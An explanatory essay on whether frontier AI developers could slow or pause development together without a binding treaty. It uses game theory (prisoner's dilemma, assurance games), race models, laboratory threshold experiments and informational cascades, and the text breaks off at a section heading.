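# How AI Developers Can Hold Back Together Without a Binding Agreement

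## What does coordination without a binding agreement mean?

AI developers coordinate without a binding agreement when several of them hold back from a risky step without a treaty or enforceable contract requiring it. They may have similar reasons for caution, copy one another, want to protect their reputations, or fear that customers, investors, employees and governments will penalise them. People coordinate in these ways all the time, mostly without noticing. Whether the companies building advanced AI could do the same became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when many people inside them said that the companies might need to slow down and that none could do it alone.

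The reasoning is plainest in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. It thought a pause by one company, though possible at once, would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was in front. The following week OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By the end of July, 1,171 employees of competing companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown and cited the "intense competitive pressure" on each company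 and country not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. A company and all its rivals could therefore think a slowdown desirable, say so publicly and still continue at full speed.

### Who would hold back, and from what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. There are not many. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that a national safety law should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In the United States the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers are close behind, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download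 and run. Much of the worry about slowing down concerns the lead, which is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at full speed. A holdout is a developer that keeps going at full speed while the others hold back.

Restraint means not taking a step in AI development that one could take, because of its risks. For example, a company shows restraint if it has the chips for a training run but postpones it because it cannot yet monitor the resulting model. Postponing the run for lack of spare chips would not count.

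Restraint can mean a pause or a slowdown, and public debate often treats them as the same thing. A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a defined kind of AI training or deployment. A slowdown is continued progress at a deliberately lower rate, which company leaders in 2026 call "pacing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown when he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities less quickly, and added that progress "will still seem fast" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the July statement's signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. A pause also requires the parties to decide more in advance. Anthropic says that for a pause to be credible, they would have to decide what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

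Older writing uses "slowing down" more loosely. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used the phrase for three things: a general slowdown in progress, as might happen if funding fell; a halt to some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe; and a shift of researchers and money away from the work that leads most directly to danger. The third can also be a form of restraint, even without a pause or any fall in total effort.

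A binding agreement is a treaty or contract that an authority can enforce against a party that breaks it. Many people assume, based on a particular view of the rivals' situation, that only a binding agreement could hold rivals back.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

That picture is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that nobody raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied it to the companies at the end of July 2026. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any lab or country that slowed down alone would risk commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

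Two bakeries on one street can show how the trap works. Each baker has to decide whether to open on Sundays. Opening wins customers from the other shop if it stays shut, and is the only way to keep one's own if it opens. If each baker cares more about customers than about a free Sunday, both will open. But customers buy no more bread in seven days than they did in six, so the bakers earn the same as before and lose their day off.

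The problem changes if each baker makes a decent living and would rather have a free Sunday than the other's customers, but still cannot afford to lose their own. Each will then stay shut if they expect the other to, but open to be safe if they expect the other to open. This is an assurance game, where each party prefers to hold back if the others do, and to race if they do not.

Game theorists compare such situations by looking for equilibria, which are sets of choices, one for each party, where no party gains by changing its choice alone. When the bakers care most about customers, the only equilibrium is for both to open. The more contented bakers have two equilibria, one where both open and one where both shut. They prefer the second, but they can both stay open for years because neither gains by closing alone.

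A promise is more likely to hold in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If the bakers are in a prisoner's dilemma and shake hands on closing, each has a reason to open even if they trust the other to close. They need someone who can punish a breach, such as a landlord who can fine them. In an assurance game the handshake may be enough, because a baker who believes the other will close wants to close too. But a baker who is willing to close may still open, for fear that the other doesn't know they are willing. This doubt goes away when the bakers' willingness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that developers might need ways to coordinate.

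It is unclear whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game has those preferences. The statement was not quite a conditional pledge, which is a public promise to hold back if named others do the same, because Anthropic stated an expectation and named nobody. In the same essay, the company called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. That temptation is central to the prisoner's dilemma. Which game the companies are in depends on what each developer thinks it would gain by winning and lose in a catastrophe. Grace used small payoff games to show how raising the chance of catastrophe can turn one game into the other.

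### Grace's everyday cases

Grace was answering a common objection to slowing AI, that it would require coordinating the entire world, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. She thought this objection relied on too narrow an image of coordination, as something explicit and centralised that included every party on Earth, with each resisting a constant incentive to cheat. Grace accepted that coordination could take this form, and did not think even that was hopeless, since the world has coordinated on nuclear non-proliferation. But she thought there were other ways to get lots of people to do one thing when they might have done another, and gave four examples from ordinary life.

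People all over the world avoid eating sand without any agreement to do so, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and almost everybody can see that. This is an example of correlated incentives, where separate parties make the same choice for similar reasons without a deal between them. Grace argued that AI could come to resemble this case. If building a certain system would be bad even for the person who built it, a sensible developer would decline to build it even with no rivals, and the world would mainly need good information. She added that someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

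Her second case is bestiality. She wrote that some people probably think it morally acceptable, but enough people disagree that anyone who engaged in it would risk enormous stigma. Unlike the person who leaves sand alone, someone who holds back for this reason is protecting their reputation with people who object to the act, and may see nothing wrong with it themselves. For an AI company, those people might be customers or the researchers it hopes to hire.

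Victorian clothing is another example. Grace thinks that historic dress is arguably often better looking than modern dress, and that even people who strongly agree would find it unthinkable to wear it on an ordinary day. They wait for an excuse, such as a special party. Nobody would think it immoral to wear a bonnet or a frock coat, but it is "not done" and would look odd. People imitate those around them, and Grace remarked that this mechanism is very general-purpose. It works for any behaviour, sensible or not, once enough people have taken it up. If every frontier developer tested its models for a month before release, a newcomer might do the same without working out why.

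The last case is what Grace calls political correctness, the strong norms about what people may say in public. These norms do not seem to depend on a large majority agreeing with them. A core of convinced people punishes violations, others join in because they fear being punished if they don't, and each new recruit adds to the pressure on the rest. Grace suggested that such a norm could persist even if very few people accepted the original reasons for it. This is distributed enforcement, in which many separate parties penalize people for breaking a norm, with no central authority. It overlaps with reputation, because public shaming is one of the penalties. But someone can lose a reputation merely because others think less of them, whereas enforcement requires others to act and to have a reason to do so. An insurer that refused to cover a reckless developer would be enforcing a norm in this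 sense, and so would engineers who resigned from that developer.

The fourfold division is slightly neater than Grace's own. Her summary of the cases lists correlated reasons, the wish to do what others are doing, spread-out dynamics such as punishment, and "collaboration in thinking about a topic", which none of her examples illustrates. Stigma deserves its own category for AI companies because so many of their commitments are public statements backed by little except the company's reputation.

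Grace expected readers to find the examples odd and remote from AI. None is a prisoner's dilemma, as she said, and none involves an explicit agreement that people then have an incentive to break. A critic can reply that coordination is easy in these cases for that reason, since nobody stands to make trillions of dollars from sand. The examples show that many people can settle on the same conduct with nobody in charge, but they don't show that AI development is a similar case, which depends on how developers see their own gains and losses. Grace claimed only that these dynamics are all potentially relevant, and that theorists who consider only prisoner's dilemmas and binding commitments have left out much of how groups behave.

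In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei as people who say AI poses a huge risk but are racing anyway. She asked whether a pause would really not happen if they talked it over and decided that they wanted to pause together. She granted that China's leader would also have to agree, but asked what exactly made that impossible.

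### Where the boundary lies

Governments, like companies, can coordinate in these ways. Widespread concern about AI might produce what Grace called "a wide crop of local regulation", which could coordinate the world without a central organiser if the rules were similar in different places. She thought similar rules could arise because governments have similar interests and because norms spread among governments, as they do among individuals. Any rational government, in her view, should worry about losing power to automated systems whose goals nobody can verify.

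Something like this has happened on a small scale among American states. California, New York and Illinois each advanced a law on frontier AI safety, and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described them as moving the country toward a common baseline, a process OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI supported all three measures and, as Lehane wrote in September, encouraged other states to converge on the same safeguards. Legislators were also in touch with one another. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws jointly urged the AI labs to work together on pacing. It is hard to tell how far the states imitated one another and how far they acted from shared interest, but no state was obligated to the others.

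Laws are a slightly awkward case because they bind the companies under them. A federal statute that capped the pace of training would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither would need to trust the other. But if the United States and China each passed such a statute for its own reasons, either could repeal it the next year without breaking a promise to anyone. Separately adopted national laws therefore count as decentralised coordination between countries, however strictly each government enforces its own.

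Voluntary accords are also decentralised, even when they look official. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments with six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The companies committed to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but the accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A signatory that ignored it would face pressure from the public, its staff and perhaps the president. An accord also doesn't have to involve slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

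Public pledges are also voluntary measures. On 12 September 2026, for example, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary actions under separate headings.

An enforceable treaty would count as a binding agreement. The United States and China would have such an agreement if they signed a treaty that capped training and gave some body the power to penalise breaches. Verification alone would not be enough, because inspectors who could only report that a developer had broken its word would leave the response to everyone else. A treaty that nobody could enforce would work much like a pledge between governments.

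## When is holding back in a developer's own interest?

Two developers without a treaty will both hold back if each expects to do better by holding back. This depends mostly on how likely each thinks a disaster is, how much it stands to gain by winning, and what it thinks the other will do. Grace combined these factors in three small games that differ only in how dangerous it is to build AI.

### Three games in one table

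In Grace's arms race, a player spends one unit to build weapons, and a player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. In her suicide race, everything is destroyed if even one player builds, so both players lose their ten units, and anyone who built also loses the unit they spent. In her safety-or-suicide race, building destroys everything half the time, and the rest of the time the arms race's payoffs apply.

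One table can represent all three, with *p* as the probability that building leads to disaster, whether one developer builds or both do. A developer that builds alone loses 1 by building, then gains 10 if there is no disaster and loses 10 if there is, for an average of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each gets −1 − 10*p* on average. A developer that holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to its rival or in the disaster.

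| What happens | Developer's expected payoff | Arms race (*p* = 0) | Safety-or-suicide race (*p* = 0.5) | Suicide race (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 9 − 20*p* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| It holds back, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other developer holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p* and holding back yields 0, so building is better when *p* is below 0.45. If the other developer builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better when *p* is below 0.9.

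Below 0.45, each developer does better by building whether or not the other builds, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 0.9, each does better by holding back even if the other builds. Grace concluded that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race or anywhere near one. She argued that someone who thinks powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because others are building it.

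### How sure of the others a developer has to be

In the assurance range, a developer has to guess whether its rival will hold back. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to that. If the developer holds back, it loses 10 if the rival builds, so its expected payoff is −10(1 − *q*). If it builds, its expected payoff is 9 − 20*p* if the rival holds back and −1 − 10*p* if the rival builds, with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 0.9/*p* − 1.

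At *p* = 0.5, the developer needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back. Even if it thought building had an even chance of destroying everything, it would still do better to build if it saw a one-in-four chance that its rival would. The required confidence falls quickly as the danger grows, to 50% at *p* = 0.6 and 20% at *p* = 0.75. Just above *p* = 0.45, the developer would have to be almost certain that its rival would hold back.

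More rivals make this harder. If one builder is enough to leave everybody else behind, a developer with five rivals needs to be 80% sure that all five will hold back. If they decide independently, it has to be about 96% sure of each, since 0.96⁵ is roughly 0.8. Real rivals probably don't decide independently, because they read much of the same evidence and watch one another, so they will tend to hold back together or build together. If all five always did the same thing, being 80% sure of one would be enough. Outside inspection and other ways of raising that confidence can therefore change what a developer does, even if they don't change the danger. Repeated play can too, because developers that expect to meet again can reward or punish each other's past choices.

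### What survives a change of payoffs

Grace acknowledged that she invented these payoffs. She pointed out, for example, that the downside of human extinction is not ten times the research cost of building powerful AI. The figures of 0.45, 0.9 and 80% are therefore not estimates for any real company.

The point at which the prisoner's dilemma ends depends on how much each developer would lose in a disaster. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the dilemma ends when the risk *p* reaches about 8%. A developer that puts the risk at 10% is then in an assurance game, and must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be in its own interest. One that puts the risk at 50% needs to be only 8% sure. If the loss is 1,000, the prisoner's dilemma ends just below 1%. Developers that think extinction would be vastly worse than losing a race can therefore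 be in an assurance game even at low levels of risk.

The upper boundary stays at 0.9, however bad the disaster is. A developer whose rival is building anyway faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it builds too, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. It can only weigh the cost of building against the chance that there will be anything left to protect. This result depends on a second builder adding nothing to the danger. If every additional builder makes disaster more likely, a developer reduces the danger by holding back, and that can be worthwhile even while others race if the disaster is bad enough.

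The three ranges still come in the same order as long as the prize is worth more than the cost of building and a disaster would harm the developers beyond the loss of the prize. As the danger rises, the developers move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game and then to restraint. A worse disaster widens the assurance range and narrows the prisoner's dilemma range. But unless the danger is extreme, a developer in this table should build if it is sure its rival is building.

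Grace's friends argued for racing even at high risk. If there is even a small chance of survival, and one's own side would use the technology slightly better than the other, then the whole future depends on who wins. Grace built a fuller model to examine this argument. In it, two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort a player puts into capabilities relative to its rival, the more likely it is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Each player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's.

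She then chose assumptions that seem to favor racing. In her scenario, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities. It is also slightly less trustworthy, with a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AGI is aligned. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts a player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, and half of that safety work benefits the rival.

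The player's best choice in this model is still to put everything into safety. Racing gains the player roughly two or three percentage points, because it wins half the time and so avoids the rival's 5% chance of a spoiled outcome. Working on safety gains roughly seven points, because it gets the rival halfway to full safety and removes about half of the 14% chance of doom or lock-in. By the same estimate, racing would be better if less than about a fifth of the safety work reached the rival, so a developer that keeps its safety research secret, or whose rival ignores it, cannot rely on this argument. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good. She concluded from them only that whether to go faster or slower is sensitive to many parameters within plausible ranges, and that people's intuitions about racing don't match the calculations.

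### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known predecessor of Grace's games, models how much safety a team would give up to win. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value they place on a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams, and falls from 1 with no enmity to 0 with full enmity.

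A team that cuts its safety precautions slightly is more likely to win the race, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. At equilibrium, these two effects balance. Teams take more risk when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by making its own victory dangerous.

Suppose enmity is full, and the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero with two teams and 60% with five. When each team knows only its own capability, the probabilities are 33% and 67%. When every team knows every team's capability, they are 42% and 67%.

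So more teams usually meant more danger. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The researchers were also surprised to find that teams were safest when they knew nobody's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop enough precautions to stay ahead, but a team without that knowledge has no particular rival to respond to.

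In the model, teams cannot opt out of the race. Each team makes one choice, some team always wins, and a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. The model can show how reckless a race becomes, but not whether the teams would have preferred to stop.

Later work has mostly supported the finding about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number they race even though the expected payoff is negative.

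The finding on information has held up less well. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) revised the analysis more thoroughly by letting firms change course over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to a maximum speed, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at maximum speed. There is no risk of disaster while neither firm's capability exceeds the level safety research has reached. Once either firm exceeds that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each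 firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

Fudenberg and Koh found three possible outcomes, in much the same order as in Grace's table. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Holding back here means that the firms run up to the level safety research has reached, then slow to its pace.

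In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The firms can hold back together if the hazard from racing, summarised as a constant rate, is at least 0.5. Above 1, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, those cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with it is already moving at nearly top speed.

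In the middle range, two well-meaning firms can get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh worked out what a firm with a small lead would earn against a rival that never slows down. It gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. The firm would lose only about 1.5% by slowing first, but if it maximises profit it will race at once. A leader already far beyond what safety research can handle will also race forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would cost it too much.

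Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues found. At intermediate danger, a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival responds, and a long enough delay makes joint restraint impossible. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back on condition that the other does, which requires seeing each other's progress. Since real developers can change course from month to month, the newer model seems the better guide on this point.

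Both firms in that model are alike, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states of unequal strength. Each can pause the development of superintelligence or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues found worlds corresponding to Grace's three ranges, and a fourth that they call Subversion. In Subversion, the leading state is likely to win and fears a catastrophe, so it pauses. The trailing state sees a small chance to overtake and fears a catastrophe less, so it races, and the leader's caution puts it at a disadvantage. Roussel and colleagues also found that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks and as states grow less certain that superintelligence is possible at all. They thought the room for a moratorium currently looked limited, though growing.

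*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan's players decide when to deploy AGI in a race that is already under way, where the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so the loss appears in both of the payoffs a player compares and cancels out. Greater danger therefore deters nobody and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. For the same reason, Tan expects that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would fail to slow the race. He proposes making the deploying party privately liable for the harm, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad.

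Tan's cancellation also sets the upper boundary in Grace's table at 0.9, and it applies when the rival is going ahead regardless. Tan contrasted his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint if they would lose more from misalignment than a first mover would gain. Pessimists and optimists therefore disagree largely about whether one developer's restraint can still change what the others do. If it cannot, Tan's reasoning is hard to reject at any ordinary level of risk.

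There is some evidence that people attend more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The last two results came from an unplanned analysis, so they need repeating. Each player's risk was private, which ought to have deterred them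 more than a danger shared with everyone.

### One mistaken developer is enough

The models above assume that developers know how dangerous a step is. Correlated incentives are weakest when they don't, because developers with similar reasons make similar choices only if they judge the situation similarly.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem for several agents who all care only about the common good. Each can take a step that would affect all the others, and each acts on its own judgement of whether the step would help. They will take the step more often than they should, because any one of them can go ahead even if all the others refrain.

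Suppose a training run is dangerous, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of misjudging it as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance would be 89%. To bring it down to 20% with five developers, each would have to judge correctly about 96% of the time. Shared evidence reduces the problem only if the evidence is good. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, a mistaken decision to go ahead would be less likely than with independent errors, but when it happened, all five would make it.

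Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower, and a developer could make a similar allowance. Suppose each developer judges a step correctly 80% of the time, whether it is safe or dangerous. One developer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then judges the step safe. If it learns that four rivals have judged the step dangerous, the odds are 64 to 1 that they are right. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that the curse affects agents less when they allow for their own fallibility.

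Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" that would discourage agents from acting alone on their own judgement. AI developers would find it hard to follow. A rival that hasn't taken a step may think it dangerous, or may lack the chips or the know-how. The leader in particular will often face steps that nobody else can take yet, so it can learn little from the fact that nobody has. Unlike the agents in the example, developers also stand to profit from going ahead, and so have a motive to believe that a step is safe.

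### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate researchers have tested in the laboratory what happens when a group knows there is a danger line but not where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could give a common pool up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before giving, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, knowing that neither was binding.

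In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, the computer would draw it at random afterwards from 145–155, 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200, depending on the version. The average was always 150, and only the width of the range changed.

Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would break down once the range was wider than about 16 chips, because the last chip would then cost a student more than it was worth. Suppose the others have given enough that one more expensive chip from a student would reach the top of the range. After the €0.05 return, that chip costs the student €0.95. With a range of ten chips, it cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so the student gains by giving it. With a range of 20, it cuts the chance by a twentieth, which is worth only €0.75, so the student is better off keeping the money. The wider range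 turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster would still cost the student €15.

The students behaved much as predicted. When they knew the threshold, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance. No group avoided it with a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. With 100 to 200, one group cut its risk by 7%. The share of students who gave at least as much as they had pledged also fell as the range widened, from 98% when the threshold was known to 80% for the narrowest range, then 55%, 46% and finally 18%.

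However, in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiments, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad crossing the line would be. Developers may therefore be able to hold back together even if they disagree about whether advanced AI would kill millions or everybody. Disagreement about which model would be the dangerous one is a greater obstacle.

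Better warnings may help less than one would hope. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens and would lose 90% of those they kept if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, 64% of groups gave that much. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only 28% did. Other groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was higher than they had thought. After a warning that put it between 135 and 165, 28% of these groups reached 150 tokens. After a more precise warning, between 145 and 155, 36% did. Neither result was significantly better than with no warning. Groups gave more after the warnings, but they had given too little before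 them.

These experiments fit AI only loosely. The developers' problem is harder in one respect, because a careful developer cannot make up for a reckless one if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, whereas generous players could make up for stingy ones. Hurlstone and colleagues also noted that in earlier studies, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none. A vague danger line may therefore still lead developers to hold back somewhat, even if not enough.

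Nobody has located the point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous with anything near the precision these groups needed. Developers also approach that point in small steps. A model slightly better than the last is usually profitable and harmless, so the case for stopping looks weak at every step, even when the next model would be catastrophically dangerous.

### Disagreement, private gain and good information

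Grace's example of people not eating sand works because nearly everyone agrees that sand is bad to eat and whoever eats it suffers for it. With AI, people may disagree about whether building it is harmful, and the developer who builds it may not be the one who suffers.

A developer that thinks the risk of disaster is high may still build because another developer thinks it is low. Suppose two developers have Grace's original payoffs, but one puts the risk at 60% and the other at 20%. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would hold back if the optimist did, but it knows the optimist is building, and 60% is below the 90% at which it would hold back regardless. So it builds too, with an expected payoff of −7 by its own estimate, compared with 0 if both had held back. Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Roussel and colleagues cite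 surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while about half or more put the chance lower.

The table also assumes that a disaster would harm the developer as much as anyone else. That is true of extinction, which would kill a company's executives along with everyone else, but a lesser disaster could harm millions of strangers while the company's owners lost only their investment. If a disaster wiped out the prize but did the developer no other harm, the prisoner's dilemma in Grace's table would extend to *p* = 0.9, and there would be no assurance range. Fudenberg and Koh assumed firms of nearly this kind, which lose their future profits in a disaster and care about nothing else. They noted that holding back would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. The private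 liability Tan proposed would have a similar effect if someone could impose it.

Grace's reply to much of this is that good information can help a great deal, and she did not think people were hard to convince. In surveys she cited, the median machine learning researcher already gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. She thought many people were intellectually persuaded but had not acted on it. She had discussed the subject with strangers, including many taxi drivers, without much difficulty. She also suspected that most people had never heard the arguments, and that some would worry more if they knew that nobody writes a modern AI system line by line.

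This reply is strongest where the danger is extreme, because a developer that understood such a danger would stop regardless of what its rivals did. It also has some force at lower levels of risk. Information that persuaded the optimist above to raise its estimate from 20% to 50% would move it into an assurance game, where mutual restraint is possible. But in the threshold experiments, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 or even 20 did not help Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, so knowing moderately more about the danger might not change what developers do.

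A developer can also know the danger without knowing what its rivals intend. Grace accepted that holding back in the hope of mutual restraint doesn't necessarily make sense if one knows that the other side is mistaken and racing anyway. But she thought it was a good strategy in theory when combined with talking to the other side. She pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree.

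## Why do developers copy each other's caution and each other's haste?

A developer that doesn't know what its rivals intend can still see what they do, and often has good reason to copy them. If one company delays a model to test it, others may delay theirs, and if one cuts testing short to release sooner, others may do the same.

### Why a company follows its rivals

A rival's choice can reveal what the rival knows. When a competitor holds back a model after testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, companies with similar models have reason to look harder at their own. But Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) shows how this kind of learning can go wrong. Suppose several developers consider the same kind of training run, one after another. Each first thinks the run is equally likely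 to be safe or dangerous, then runs private tests that are right 80% of the time. It goes ahead if the run seems more likely to be safe than dangerous, and trusts its own tests if the odds are even. If the first two go ahead, the third can infer that both got good results, which makes the odds 16 to 1 that the run is safe. A bad result of its own would only cut the odds to 4 to 1, so it goes ahead whatever its tests show. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice, and goes ahead for the same reason.

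If the run is dangerous, there is a 4% chance that the first two developers both misjudge it and everyone else follows them. Two false alarms could just as easily stop everyone from doing something safe. A developer that demanded better odds than 4 to 1, as it should if a mistake could be catastrophic, would pay more attention to its own bad result. Publishing test results along with decisions would also help, because the fourth developer would then see the third's bad result, and a bad result of its own would bring the odds down to even.

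Companies also copy each other because acting differently from their rivals puts them at a disadvantage. A company that spends three extra months on testing can lose customers to a rival that has already released its model, while one that skips a test all its rivals run has to explain itself to journalists and to the researchers it wants to hire. A company can face both pressures at once, and may respond by running the test quickly.

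Once several companies do something, outsiders come to expect it of the rest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes how voluntary safety policies became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A company that ignored a practice while it was voluntary may therefore have to follow it later by law. However, the legal requirement can be narrower than the voluntary practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, and the company keeps a separate voluntary policy for cases where its own practices go further.

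### Granovetter's thresholds

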